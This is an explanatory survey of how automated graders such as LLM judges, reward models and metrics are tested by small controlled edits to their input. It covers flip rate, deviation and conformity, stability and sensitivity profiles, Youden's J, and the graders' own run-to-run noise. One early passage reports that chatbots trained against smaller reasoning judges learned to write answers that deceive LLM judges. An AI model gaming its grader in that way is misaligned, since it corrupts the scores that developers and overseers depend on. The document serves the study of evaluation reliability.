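# Sensitivity and stability of automated graders under controlled changes to their input

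## What does it mean to test a grader by changing its input?

An automated grader is a program that assigns a score, label or preference to an AI system's output. Developers rely on graders because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because much of what a chatbot produces, such as essays or advice, has no single correct form that a simple program could check. A perturbation test examines the grader by changing one thing in its input and comparing its verdicts on the two versions. Some changes should affect the score and others should not, so the tester can spot a grading error without first deciding what score the original deserved.

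### Kinds of grader

Most current graders are language models. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the material and an instruction to assess it. One sample instruction in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is to write out the reasoning and then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A reward model outputs only a number. Developers typically train one on pairwise preferences, as *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes. They collect pairs of answers, record which one people preferred in each pair, and adjust the model until the preferred answer tends to receive the higher number. Older graders, which researchers usually call metrics, apply a formula, for instance by counting the words that a machine translation shares with a human one.

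Today's formats go back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). A judge can score a single answer, or compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. Comparison requires many more judgments as the number of systems grows, because the number of pairs grows with its square. Single scores require fewer judgments, but they may miss subtle differences, and they tend to shift when the developer replaces the judge with another model. Teachers and examiners nevertheless need single scores, which *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links to educational feedback and to grading against a rubric, the written scoring criteria that the developer gives the grader.

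Either format can include a reference answer. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of including one when GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes metrics that compare a translation with a human reference from metrics that compare it directly with the source text. Comparing with the source text is harder but needs no bilingual expert. A grader's evidence is everything it receives besides the answer (question, source text, reference answer, image or context).

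### Where the scores go

Automated graders are used most visibly in benchmarks. When researchers publish a new training method, a grader's score is often the only evidence that it works. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) states that more than 90 per cent of recent papers on preference optimisation (training a model on comparisons between answers) report only results from the automated evaluator AlpacaEval.

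Safety research also relies on graders. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026) computed its headline figures from labels assigned by LLM judges. Each final label combined several smaller decisions, so a label could be wrong even if most of those decisions were right. The study therefore checked the final labels against four human raters and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

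A grader's faults do the most damage when its scores are used to train another model, because training pushes that model towards whatever the grader rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) studied this in a controlled experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, and then used these smaller judges to train chatbots. When the judge scored answers without reasoning first, the chatbot's score from that judge kept rising while its score from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Chatbots trained with reasoning judges did score well with gpt-oss-120b, but largely by learning to write answers that deceive LLM judges. Before the judges were used to train chatbots, the two types had looked much closer in quality, as measured by their agreement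 with the gold standard on a fixed test set.

A grader's mistakes average out over thousands of outputs only if they are random. In a case from June 2026, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a study of AI agents working in teams, in which a judge looked for statements that were incompatible with the facts. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, it repeated the false statement, and the judge counted this as a hallucination. The set-up under study affected how often agents made such reports, so the error biased the comparison in one direction. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the error under the original scoring method, so a stronger judge would not have helped.

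### Agreement with people, and its limits

Researchers usually validate a grader by having people label a sample of the same material and counting how often the grader agrees with them. Zheng and colleagues reported in June 2023 that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people matched each other, a result that did much to establish LLM judges. The procedure has changed little since. In September 2026, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compared its three LLM judges with five experts using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On whether a submission relied on memorised material, kappa was 0.77 between the judge and the experts, and ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts. The other two judges also fell within the range for pairs of experts.

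Agreement with human labels is worth measuring, because a grader that disagrees with everybody is useless, and the rate at which humans agree with each other gives a sensible upper limit to expect from the grader. But a match between the grader's label and a human's doesn't show how the grader reached its label.

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, describe a case from March 2026 in which Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave more than 9 out of 10 to a pitch deck for a company selling school tutoring in China, praising its formatting and confident projections. China had banned for-profit tutoring of that kind in 2021. When the judges had to write down relevant background knowledge before scoring, Claude's score dropped to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's to 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. The same procedure lowered agreement between judges across the wider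 experiment, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the judges had earlier agreed because of surface polish. This inference is less secure than the example, because the procedure also had each judge write its own rubric. Merely giving the judges the same rubric headings restored 62 per cent of total agreement, so part of the drop probably comes from judges applying different criteria.

Surface features can also produce agreement with people. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) found that simple programs using only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67.4 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench, the question set on which GPT-4 reached 80 per cent agreement. The two percentages were calculated differently, so the gap between them is not meaningful. Still, a good part of the agreement that looks like skilled judgement on that set can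 be achieved without assessing the quality of the answers.

Agreement among several LLM judges does not establish that their scores match human judgment. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (August 2026) had three LLM judges and three human annotators score legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the humans. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). Some of that weakness must come from the annotators, who agreed so little that their average is an unreliable standard.

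Many validations measure agreement on the rankings of whole systems, which hides errors on single answers. Song and colleagues' three judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends measuring agreement label by label for this reason. A reward signal in training acts on single answers, so the lower figure is the relevant one for training.

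Automated rankings become unreliable when the systems are close in quality. In November 2025, Xu and colleagues compared the rankings of several automated evaluators with those of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and −1 when they order every pair the opposite way. Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the advantage of long answers, had a tau of 0.869 over all systems. When Xu and colleagues kept only the pairs whose AlpacaEval scores were within two points of each other, roughly the size of improvement that papers report, tau fell to 0.196. For Arena-Hard, another popular evaluator, it fell from 0.773 to 0.207. WildBench, which averages comparisons against three reference models, had a higher tau of 0.455 on close pairs, although no single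 reference gave a tau above zero.

Some decline is unavoidable, since any noisy instrument is worse at ranking things that are close in quality, and human votes between near-equals are noisy as well. The Arena rankings also date from May 2024, so the systems are old. But developers choosing between two versions of their own model are nearly always comparing systems of similar quality, and they cannot judge from the headline correlation how far to trust the result.

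### Preserving and changing edits

A paired test checks whether a grader's score responds to the right things, which is a narrower question than whether the grader agrees with people. Suppose a medicine leaflet reads "one tablet twice daily with food", and a chatbot, asked how to take the tablets, answers "Take one tablet twice a day, with food." A grader scores the answer. This unaltered input is the base item, and a tester can edit it in several ways.

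| Edited answer | If the grader scores accuracy | If the grader scores politeness |
|---|---|---|
| "Have a tablet two times a day, along with a meal." | Score should stay | Score should stay |
| "Take one tablet twice a day, without food." | Score should fall | Score should stay |
| "Take one tablet twice a day, with food, as anyone who can read would know." | Score should stay | Score should fall |

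For accuracy, the reworded answer is a preserving edit because it doesn't change the correct score. Turning "with" into "without" is a changing edit because it does. The insult in the last row is preserving for accuracy but changing for politeness, so we can't classify an edit without knowing what the grader is supposed to measure.

The size of an edit also doesn't show whether the verdict should change. The first row replaces most of the sentence and should have no effect, while the second alters a single word and could harm a patient. Chen and colleagues conclude that counting altered words cannot separate edits that should change the verdict from those that should not. Someone has to decide the correct verdict before and after the edit, and they gave that decision to human annotators because letting a model decide would amount to testing models against themselves. Leiter and colleagues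 tried existing techniques for automatically generating adversarial inputs, which are supposed to make a metric err without altering the meaning of the text, and concluded that they were unsuitable because they often did alter it.

The tester can also edit the evidence. If they change the leaflet to read "on an empty stomach" and leave the answer alone, the answer becomes wrong, and a grader that still gives it full marks is basing its score on something other than the leaflet.

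A paired test set is a collection of base items, each with an edited version and a stated expectation for the score. It gives separate results for stability, which is how reliably the grader keeps its score under preserving edits, and sensitivity, which is how reliably it changes its score under changing edits. Neither result is very informative alone. A grader that returned 7 for every input would be perfectly stable, much like the thermometer fixed at one reading in Chen and colleagues' comparison. A grader that returned random numbers would look sensitive because its score would change on most changing edits.

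Comparing a pair of versions adds control that a human label alone doesn't provide. The two versions share a subject and nearly all their wording, and a careful tester also keeps their length and layout the same. If the score changes, there are few possible causes other than the edit and the grader's own randomness.

### Where the method comes from

Software engineers have long had to test programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. One solution, metamorphic testing, checks whether the outputs for two related inputs are related as expected. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, May 2020) applied this to language processing with a toolkit called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. Its directional expectation tests make a change with a known effect: after the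 tester adds "You are lame." to the tweet, the sentiment score should not become more positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed the city test in 20.8 per cent of cases and a test with added negative phrases in 34.6 per cent. Neither test needs a correct label for the original tweet, so the supply of test material is practically unlimited.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, published the same year, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) focused on edits that change the right answer. They worried that models pass ordinary tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, so they asked experts to alter existing test items slightly, changing the correct label but keeping those patterns. For example, an expert might change "two" dogs to "three" in a caption for a photograph of two. Across ten datasets, models did worse on these contrast sets than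 on the original items, in some cases by 25 per cent. One person could produce roughly a thousand edited items in about a week. Gardner and colleagues also noted that such a set can reveal that a model fails but cannot confirm that it has the ability in question, because no one can write out every possible edit. The same limit applies to tests of graders.

These studies tested models that perform a task, and researchers soon applied the idea to the metrics that score such models. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, October 2020) inserted one, two or three factual errors into news and dialogue summaries and checked whether scores from ten metrics fell as the number of errors rose. ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, gave the same score when "increased" became "decreased" in a sentence about Scotland's energy output. On one set of BBC summaries, its average score even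 rose as more errors other than wrong names were added.

The broadest of these early studies, *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, September 2021), examined 25 metrics on six tasks, from translation to image captioning. It used 34 templates that each damage an output in one respect, such as fluency or coverage of the source data. Further templates make changes that should not affect the score, such as writing "two hours" for "2 hours". Fifteen annotators judged how much each kind of edit should lower the score, and Sai and colleagues compared these judgments with the actual drop in each metric's score. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, three metrics built on the language model BERT, had been among the best at matching human scores in the usual tests. In translation, all three still scored sentences far too high when a template had inserted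 a "not" or changed a name or a number.

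## How are sensitivity and stability turned into numbers?

A paired test produces two scores for every pair, y for the base item and y′ for its edited version. The tester then summarizes several hundred pairs in one or two numbers. The choice of measure matters because the same scores can make a grader look good on one measure and poor on another.

### Flip rate and mean absolute deviation

The simplest summaries are how often the score changed and how far it moved. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used both on a 1–5 scale:

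flip rate = (number of pairs where y′ ≠ y) ÷ (number of pairs)

mean absolute deviation = (sum of |y′ − y| over all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

The flip rate runs from 0 to 1 and counts a drop from 5 to 4 the same as a drop from 5 to 1. Mean absolute deviation reflects the size of the change, but it is measured in points, so its maximum depends on the scale (4 on a 1–5 scale, 9 on a 1–10 scale). The tester can compare values from different scales after dividing each by the maximum deviation for its scale.

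Flip rate and mean absolute deviation can rank graders in opposite orders. Li and colleagues kept the answers fixed and altered the instructions around them, in one case by adding a reference answer labelled as worth 5. On 2,780 human-scored answers from BiGGen Bench, this addition changed 45.5 per cent of GPT-4o's scores and 37.6 per cent of Qwen3-32B's, but the mean absolute deviation was 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o's scores changed more often but by less, with an average change of about 1.2 points per changed score, compared with 2.0 for Qwen3-32B (deviation divided by flip rate).

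Neither formula accounts for whether scores rise or fall. If every score rises by one point, the mean absolute deviation is 1 and the ranking of the answers stays the same. If half the scores rise by a point and half fall by a point, the deviation is still 1, but the ranking may change substantially.

Neither formula shows whether the new score is better than the old one. Adding the top-mark reference answer changed more of GPT-4o's scores than any other change for which Li and colleagues report flip rates, but it also brought the scores closer to those of human annotators. A reference answer gives a grader useful information, so some of those flips were presumably corrections. A flip rate therefore measures instability only if the edit should have left the score unchanged.

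Flip rates also need scores that can repeat exactly. A reward model typically outputs a long decimal, and almost any edit will shift the last few digits, so its flip rate would be close to 100 per cent for harmless and harmful edits alike. One remedy is to count a flip only when the score moves by more than a set amount. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), which studies graders that check whether two database records describe the same thing, sets this threshold at 2 points. A threshold filters out small random changes in the score but doesn't measure their size. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that raw disagreement between two versions always includes the grader's disagreement with itself.

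### Deviation and conformity

Flip rate and mean absolute deviation use the same formula whether or not the score should change. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, April 2026), which studies graders that read both images and text, instead uses one formula for edits that should lower the score and another for edits that should not change it.

Five of their nine kinds of edit take evidence away or mismatch it. The tester replaces the image with a black rectangle, blanks out the question, does both, or swaps in an unrelated question or image. The other four should be harmless, such as rotating the picture or adding a caption that describes it. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two measures are:

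deviation = average of max(y − y′, 0) ÷ (y − 1), over pairs where y > 1

conformity = average of 1 − |y − y′| ÷ max(y − 1, 10 − y), over all pairs

Deviation is the fall in the score divided by the largest fall possible. A rise counts as zero, and pairs with a base score of 1 are excluded because their score cannot fall. Conformity is 1 minus the change in either direction, divided by the largest change possible from that base score. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Lee and colleagues apply only one of them to each pair, but calculating both for the same few scores shows how they work.

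| Base score → edited score | Deviation | Conformity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 → 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 → 7 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 → 9 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 → 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 → 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 → 4 | excluded | 0.67 |

A drop from 2 to 1 gets the maximum deviation score, just as a drop from 9 to 1 does. A grader that gives many low base scores can therefore have a high deviation from very small score changes, some of which may be noise.

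The formula is also stricter than the stated expectation. Lee and colleagues write that a reliable judge should lower its score when evidence is missing or mismatched, but the formula gives the maximum deviation only when the score falls to 1. A grader that cut every score from 9 to 5 would meet the expectation on every pair but get a deviation of 0.50. Whether 1 is the right score depends on the case, because an answer about a missing photograph may still contain reasoning that the grader can check from the question. A deviation of 0.50 could therefore mean that the grader ignored half the edits or that it penalized all of them moderately.

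Graders that ignore their input provide baselines for both measures. One that gives every input a 7 has a deviation of 0 and a conformity of 1. One that picks a random score from 1 to 10, with all scores equally likely, has an expected deviation of 0.30, because random falls in score add to the deviation and random rises don't cancel them. Its expected conformity is 0.53.

These values affect the overall reliability score, which is the plain average over the nine kinds of edit. The grader that always answers 7 gets 0.44 overall, and the random one gets 0.40. The lowest overall score among the graders that Lee and colleagues tested was 0.54, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, so the range that separates real graders from useless ones starts well above zero. Lee and colleagues recognised that a constant scorer would get full marks for conformity, and as a check they report how much each grader's scores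 vary from sample to sample.

A single average also hides differences between graders. LLaVA-Critic-72B and its 7B version have nearly the same overall score, 0.63 and 0.65. Averaging the two groups of edits separately shows that the larger model is steadier under harmless edits (a conformity of 0.94 against 0.87) but worse at penalising missing or mismatched evidence (a deviation of 0.38 against 0.47).

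### The S and R profile

Chen and colleagues keep the two kinds of edit apart to the end. For a grader that returns a verdict such as pass or fail, they define:

S = probability that the verdict stays the same under a preserving edit

R = probability that the verdict changes under a changing edit

S is one minus the flip rate on preserving edits, and R is the flip rate on changing edits. Both run from 0 to 1. Neither measures how far a score moved, and R includes changes in the wrong direction. Both values also depend on the edits and items tested, so a grader has no single S that applies to every test.

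In a test with 100 pairs of each kind, a grader that keeps its verdict on 95 of the preserving edits and changes it on 32 of the changing edits has S = 0.95 and R = 0.32. A grader that always says "pass" has S = 1 and R = 0. A grader that tosses a coin for every verdict gives the same verdict twice about half the time, whatever the edit, so it has S = 0.5 and R = 0.5 on average.

When some base items have more edits than others, the tester must also decide how to weight them. Suppose the grader misses all four edits to one sentence and catches the only edit to another. Pooling the edits gives R = 0.2. Averaging within each sentence and then across sentences gives R = 0.5. Chen and colleagues use the second method because a sentence with many qualifications offers more places to edit and would otherwise dominate the result.

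Their main theoretical point is that S and R are logically independent, meaning that for any two values between 0 and 1, some grader has exactly those values of S and R. The proof constructs a grader that repeats its original verdict with probability s after a preserving edit and otherwise switches. After a changing edit, it switches with probability r. Since preserving and changing edits don't overlap, s and r can be chosen separately.

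No real grader works like this, since it would need to know in advance which kind of edit it was grading. The proof rules out any argument of the form "this grader is stable, so it must also be sensitive". It doesn't show that S and R are unrelated among real graders. Chen and colleagues also suggest that making a grader more consistent, such as by taking a majority vote over several runs, has no predicted effect on R. They had not tested this, and it looks doubtful for a noisy grader. R includes random changes of verdict, so a vote that removes the randomness could well lower R while raising S.

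### Moving the cut-off

Many graders give a score that the developer turns into a verdict by setting a pass mark, and the choice of pass mark affects both S and R. Suppose a harmless rewording moves an answer's score from 7 to 8 and a harmful edit moves it from 7 to 5. With a pass mark of 6, the reworded answer still passes and the damaged one fails, as they should. With a pass mark of 8, the rewording turns a fail into a pass, while the harmful edit doesn't change the verdict. With a pass mark of 3, all three versions pass.

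The grader's scores are identical in all three cases. A single pair of S and R values therefore describes a grader at one cut-off, which someone else may have chosen for unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues ask each grader for a graded score, try every cut-off, and plot the resulting S and R values. At each level of S, they keep the best R the grader reached at that level or a stricter one. This gives a curve much like the ROC curve in medical testing, which plots the share of sick people a test detects against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags.

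Without the curve, comparing R values can favour the worse grader. In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, grader A can reach only points where S + R = 1, while grader B can reach points where S + R = 1.05, so B is better at every level of stability. But if A's developer chooses a cut-off with S = 0.10 and R = 0.90, and B's chooses one with S = 0.95 and R = 0.10, A looks nine times as sensitive because it changes its verdict on nearly everything.

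For this reason they require each grader to have an S of at least 0.90 and then compare R, much as one would compare two smoke alarms set to give the same number of false alarms. The match is only approximate. Across their seven graders, S at the chosen cut-off ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, partly because some graders had few usable cut-offs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had nine and GLM-4.7 Flash had only two. With 96 preserving pairs, an S of about 0.92 also has a margin of error of five or six percentage points.

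The tester also chooses the level of S at which to match the graders. Two curves can cross, so one grader may have the higher R at S = 0.90 and the other at S = 0.98. A developer who can tolerate very few false alarms should compare graders at the higher S.

### Can a single number replace the pair?

Chen and colleagues argue that no single score that rises with both S and R can separate a valid grader from a broken one. One such score is the weighted average λS + (1 − λ)R, where λ is the weight on S. A grader that never changes its verdict scores λ, and one that always changes it scores 1 − λ. If the pass mark is below the larger of these, at least one grader that never reads its input will pass.

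That is correct, but the tester can set a higher pass mark. With equal weights, a grader that never changes its grade and one that always changes it both score 0.5, so any pass mark above 0.5 excludes them. The argument shows only that some pass marks are bad, not that no single score can work.

How well a single score works depends on how it combines sensitivity (S) and stability (R). The harmonic mean, 2SR ÷ (S + R), is a common way to combine two rates because it is low when either rate is low.

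| Grader | S | R | Average of S and R | Harmonic mean | S + R − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 95, changes 32 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Always says "pass" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The harmonic mean ranks the coin above the real grader, which should rule out using it for this purpose. S + R − 1 gives zero to both graders that ignore content. This equals R − (1 − S), the rate of changed verdicts on changing edits minus the rate on preserving edits. In the first row, that is 32 − 5 = 27 per 100. If a grader's changes have nothing to do with the kind of edit, the two rates are equal and the result is zero. This is true even of a loaded coin that says "pass" 90 per cent of the time, which has a high S of 0.82 but an R of 0.18, and so still scores zero.

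A value of S + R − 1 slightly above zero proves little. With 100 pairs of each kind, a grader that flips a coin can easily score anywhere between −0.14 and 0.14. A grader that looks only at length could also score well if the changing edits happened to shorten the answers and the preserving edits did not. So S + R − 1 is good for screening out graders that ignore their input, but it does not rule out graders that respond to the wrong feature of it.

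The formula has a long history in medicine as Youden's J, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that it is the right number for choosing an LLM judge. They are concerned with a judge that labels single answers, for example as violating a safety policy or not. Let a be the share of violating answers that the judge flags and b the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. If the true share of violations is x, the judge will report

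measured share = a·x + b·(1 − x)

When two models' true shares of violating answers differ by some amount, the measured shares differ by that amount multiplied by Youden's J, which is a − b. Here a is the share of violations the judge flags, and b is the share of non-violations it wrongly flags. In one example, an unnamed judge with a = 0.76 and b = 0.15 would measure a true gap of 10 percentage points as 6.1 points, and a second judge with a = 0.57 and b = 0.08 would measure it as 4.9. The second judge still has higher plain accuracy, 0.90 compared with 0.85, because only 8 per cent of the test answers were violations and it made fewer mistakes on the rest.

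Collot and colleagues also explain why they don't want two numbers. One judge may be better on the first and another on the second, leaving the developer with no clear winner. They support the choice with 100,000 simulated comparisons. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy, (J + 1) ÷ 2, was the best judge for ranking models 75 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the judge with the highest plain accuracy.

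This argument is sound for a developer who must choose one judge to estimate how common some behaviour is, but it depends on that purpose. In a paired test, R takes the place of a and 1 − S takes the place of b, so the formula carries over, but the reason for weighting the two equally may not. A grader that keeps its mark on 59 of 100 preserving edits and changes it on 68 of 100 changing edits scores 0.27, the same as a grader with 95 and 32. The first will often give different marks to two wordings of the same answer, while the second will miss about two thirds of the harmful edits. Someone screening medical advice would worry far more about the second.

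Real graders can tie in the same way. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, March 2026) tested graders on records of AI agents at work, some edited to break the rubric and others to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 11 of 16 records edited to break the rubric and on 15 of 16 edited to satisfy it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 14 and 12 right. Both models average 81 per cent and have a Youden's J of 0.625, but Opus mostly erred by overlooking violations and Gemini by reporting violations that weren't there. Sixteen records of each kind are too few to say much about the two models, but the example shows why a tester should publish both S and R. The tester can then add whatever single number suits the decision at hand.

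### Counting the direction of a change

R rises when an edit makes an answer worse and the grader changes its verdict from fail to pass. No combination of R and S corrects this weakness.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) sorts a grader's verdicts on pairs of answers into three outcomes. The pairs are based on conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with clinician-written rubrics. For each conversation, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy a rubric point and another meant to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged both. In a desired flip, the grader passes the answer meant to satisfy the point and fails the other. A wrong-direction flip is the reverse, and a "sticky" verdict is the same for both answers. Dividing each count by the number of valid pairs gives a desired-flip rate, a wrong-direction rate and a stickiness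 rate, which add up to 1.

| Outcome | Pairs (of 493) | Share | Expected from a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired flip | 186 | 37.7% | 25% |
| Wrong-direction flip | 88 | 17.8% | 25% |
| Same verdict, both pass | 107 | 21.7% | 25% |
| Same verdict, both fail | 112 | 22.7% | 25% |

The verdict differed on 274 of the 493 pairs, so R would be 0.56. Nearly a third of those changes were in the wrong direction. (The paper gives a stickiness rate of 39.6 per cent, but its own counts, 107 and 112, make 44.4 per cent.)

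Splitting R also gives a fairer comparison with chance. Desired flips minus wrong-direction flips come to 20 per cent of pairs, whereas a coin, fair or loaded, would average zero. The grader therefore had some ability to tell the answers apart, though not much, but R alone suggests that it was close to guessing, because 0.56 is barely above the coin's 0.50.

That difference is Youden's J for the grader's ordinary pass and fail labels, which is the share of satisfying answers it passed minus the share of violating answers it passed. The grader passed 293 of the 493 satisfying answers (the 186 desired flips and the 107 pairs where it passed both) and 195 of the 493 violating ones, a gap of 98 answers, or 20 per cent. A tester who knows the correct verdict for both members of each pair can therefore calculate the grader's accuracy on single answers from the same data. Here it was about 60 per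 cent.

Bagaria and colleagues also report an "inconsistency rate", which is one minus the desired-flip rate. It combines sticky verdicts with reversed ones, which probably have different causes. A grader that fails both answers may be too strict. Unless the pair is faulty, a grader that prefers the violating answer has misread the rubric or the answers.

A measure that checks the direction of a score change has to use the direction in which the correct score moves, and it is easy to use another by mistake. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, the grader sees a decision, "match" or "non-match", and scores how likely it is to be correct. The tester then flips the decision. The paper's label-following rate measures how often the score falls when "match" becomes "non-match" and rises when "non-match" becomes "match". But if "non-match" was correct, changing it to "match"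 introduces an error, and a good grader will lower its score. Such a grader therefore gets a rate of at most about 50 per cent, so 100 per cent is not the ideal. The paper explains this and treats the rate as a description of behaviour.

Dev and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the grader's verdict on each edited item with the correct verdict for that item. This accounts for the direction of change, and one accuracy figure works for both preserving and changing edits. However, it ignores the verdict on the base item. If every changing edit turns a good answer into a bad one, a grader that fails everything scores 100% on those edits, so the tester still needs items whose correct verdict is "pass".

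### Coarse scales and scores with no room to fall

A grader can detect a change but be unable to show it in its answer. For example, a grader might internally rate answers from 1 to 100, lowering its rating from 74 to 66 after a harmful edit and from 74 to 72 after a harmless one. Whether the test registers either drop depends on the scale the grader has to answer on.

| Scale for the reported score | After the harmful edit | After the harmless edit |
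|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, cut at 50 | pass → pass | pass → pass |
| 1 to 5, in bands of 20 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| 1 to 10, in bands of 10 | 8 → 7 | 8 → 8 |
| 1 to 100 | 74 → 66 | 74 → 72 |

This grader looks perfectly stable and completely insensitive on the two coarsest scales, but sensitive and unstable on the finest if the tester counts every change as a flip. Merging neighbouring scores can remove changes but never create them, so S can only rise or stay the same, and R can only fall or stay the same. A fine scale affects mean absolute deviation and conformity less, because a two-point change on a 100-point scale barely moves them.

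Dev and colleagues tested the same four graders (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on yes-or-no safety judgments and on student essays scored from 1 to 6. The graders looked much more fragile on the essays, a difference that Dev and colleagues attribute mainly to the scale. On essays that had only been paraphrased, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the expected score exactly in just 40 per cent of cases. But across the essay benchmark its average error was 0.34 of a point and its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected ones, so many of the failures must have been near misses. Anyone comparing flip rates across benchmarks should therefore check the scoring scales first.

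Asking for a finer scale doesn't always help. All seven graders in the study by Chen and colleagues used at least seven different grades, but some used most of them so rarely that only a few cut-offs made any difference. The scale can also affect how well a grader agrees with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026) compared several scales and found that agreement with human scores was closest on the 0-to-5 scale.

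Base scores at the bottom of the scale create a different problem, because the grader can't lower them further. Suppose all 100 changing edits in a test make answers worse, and a pass-or-fail grader has already failed 40 of the base items. Even if it catches all of the other 60 edits, its R is only 0.60. If it also wrongly passes 10 of the 40 after the edits make them worse, R rises to 0.70.

The measures handle these pairs differently. Flip rate and R treat them as missed changes. Mean absolute deviation includes them as zeros, which lowers the average. Conformity gives full credit to a score that stays at 1, and deviation leaves the pair out. Leaving such pairs out is sensible, but it means that each grader is tested on a slightly different set. A harsh grader that gives many 1s is tested only on the answers it scored above 1, and one that gives only 1s has no deviation score.

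How to treat a pair with a low base score depends on why the score was low. If the answer deserved the lowest score, making it worse does not alter the correct score, so the edit is not a changing one by Chen and colleagues' definition. That pair shouldn't count towards R for any grader, and the tester can remove it when building the test set. If the answer was good and the grader wrongly marked it down, the pair shows a real fault in the original score. The tester can publish the number of these pairs separately for each grader.

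## How much of a change in score is the grader's own noise?

The flip rate, S and R all count changes between two versions of an input. But graders also change their verdicts when a tester submits exactly the same input twice. If 20 of 100 preserving edits change the verdict, any number of those 20 changes could be random rather than caused by the edit. The tester can only tell how many by also measuring how often the verdict changes when the input stays the same.

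### The same input, graded twice

Much of the randomness in a language model comes from its temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a word other than the most probable one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), a study of essay scoring, ran its judges at a temperature of 0.7 and attributed between 38 and 100 per cent, depending on the judge, of the variation between repeats to that setting. *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026) summarizes earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1.

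A grader's results can change between identical runs even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable word. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of 500 coding and mathematics prompts. GPT-4.1 compared fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, seeing each pair in both orders. Three identical runs on the same day gave GPT-4.1 mini total scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. On average, 21.2 per cent of prompts changed outcome (a win for one model, a win for the other, or a tie) between two runs. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes almost cancelled out in the total.

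Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0 per cent of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The changes were also concentrated in close comparisons. A rerun changed the result for 43.4 per cent of the prompts that a separate run had scored as an exact tie, but for only about 5 per cent of those with the clearest preferences. Yorke chose the two models for their similar strength, so the 21.2 per cent probably overstates the noise in comparisons between unequal models.

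The output format also mattered. When GPT-4.1 gave only a verdict, without reasoning first, reruns changed between 2.0 and 7.0 per cent of outcomes. With Arena-Hard's usual criteria, it also called more than twice as many ties in this format as when it reasoned first, so its consistency may not reflect better judgment.

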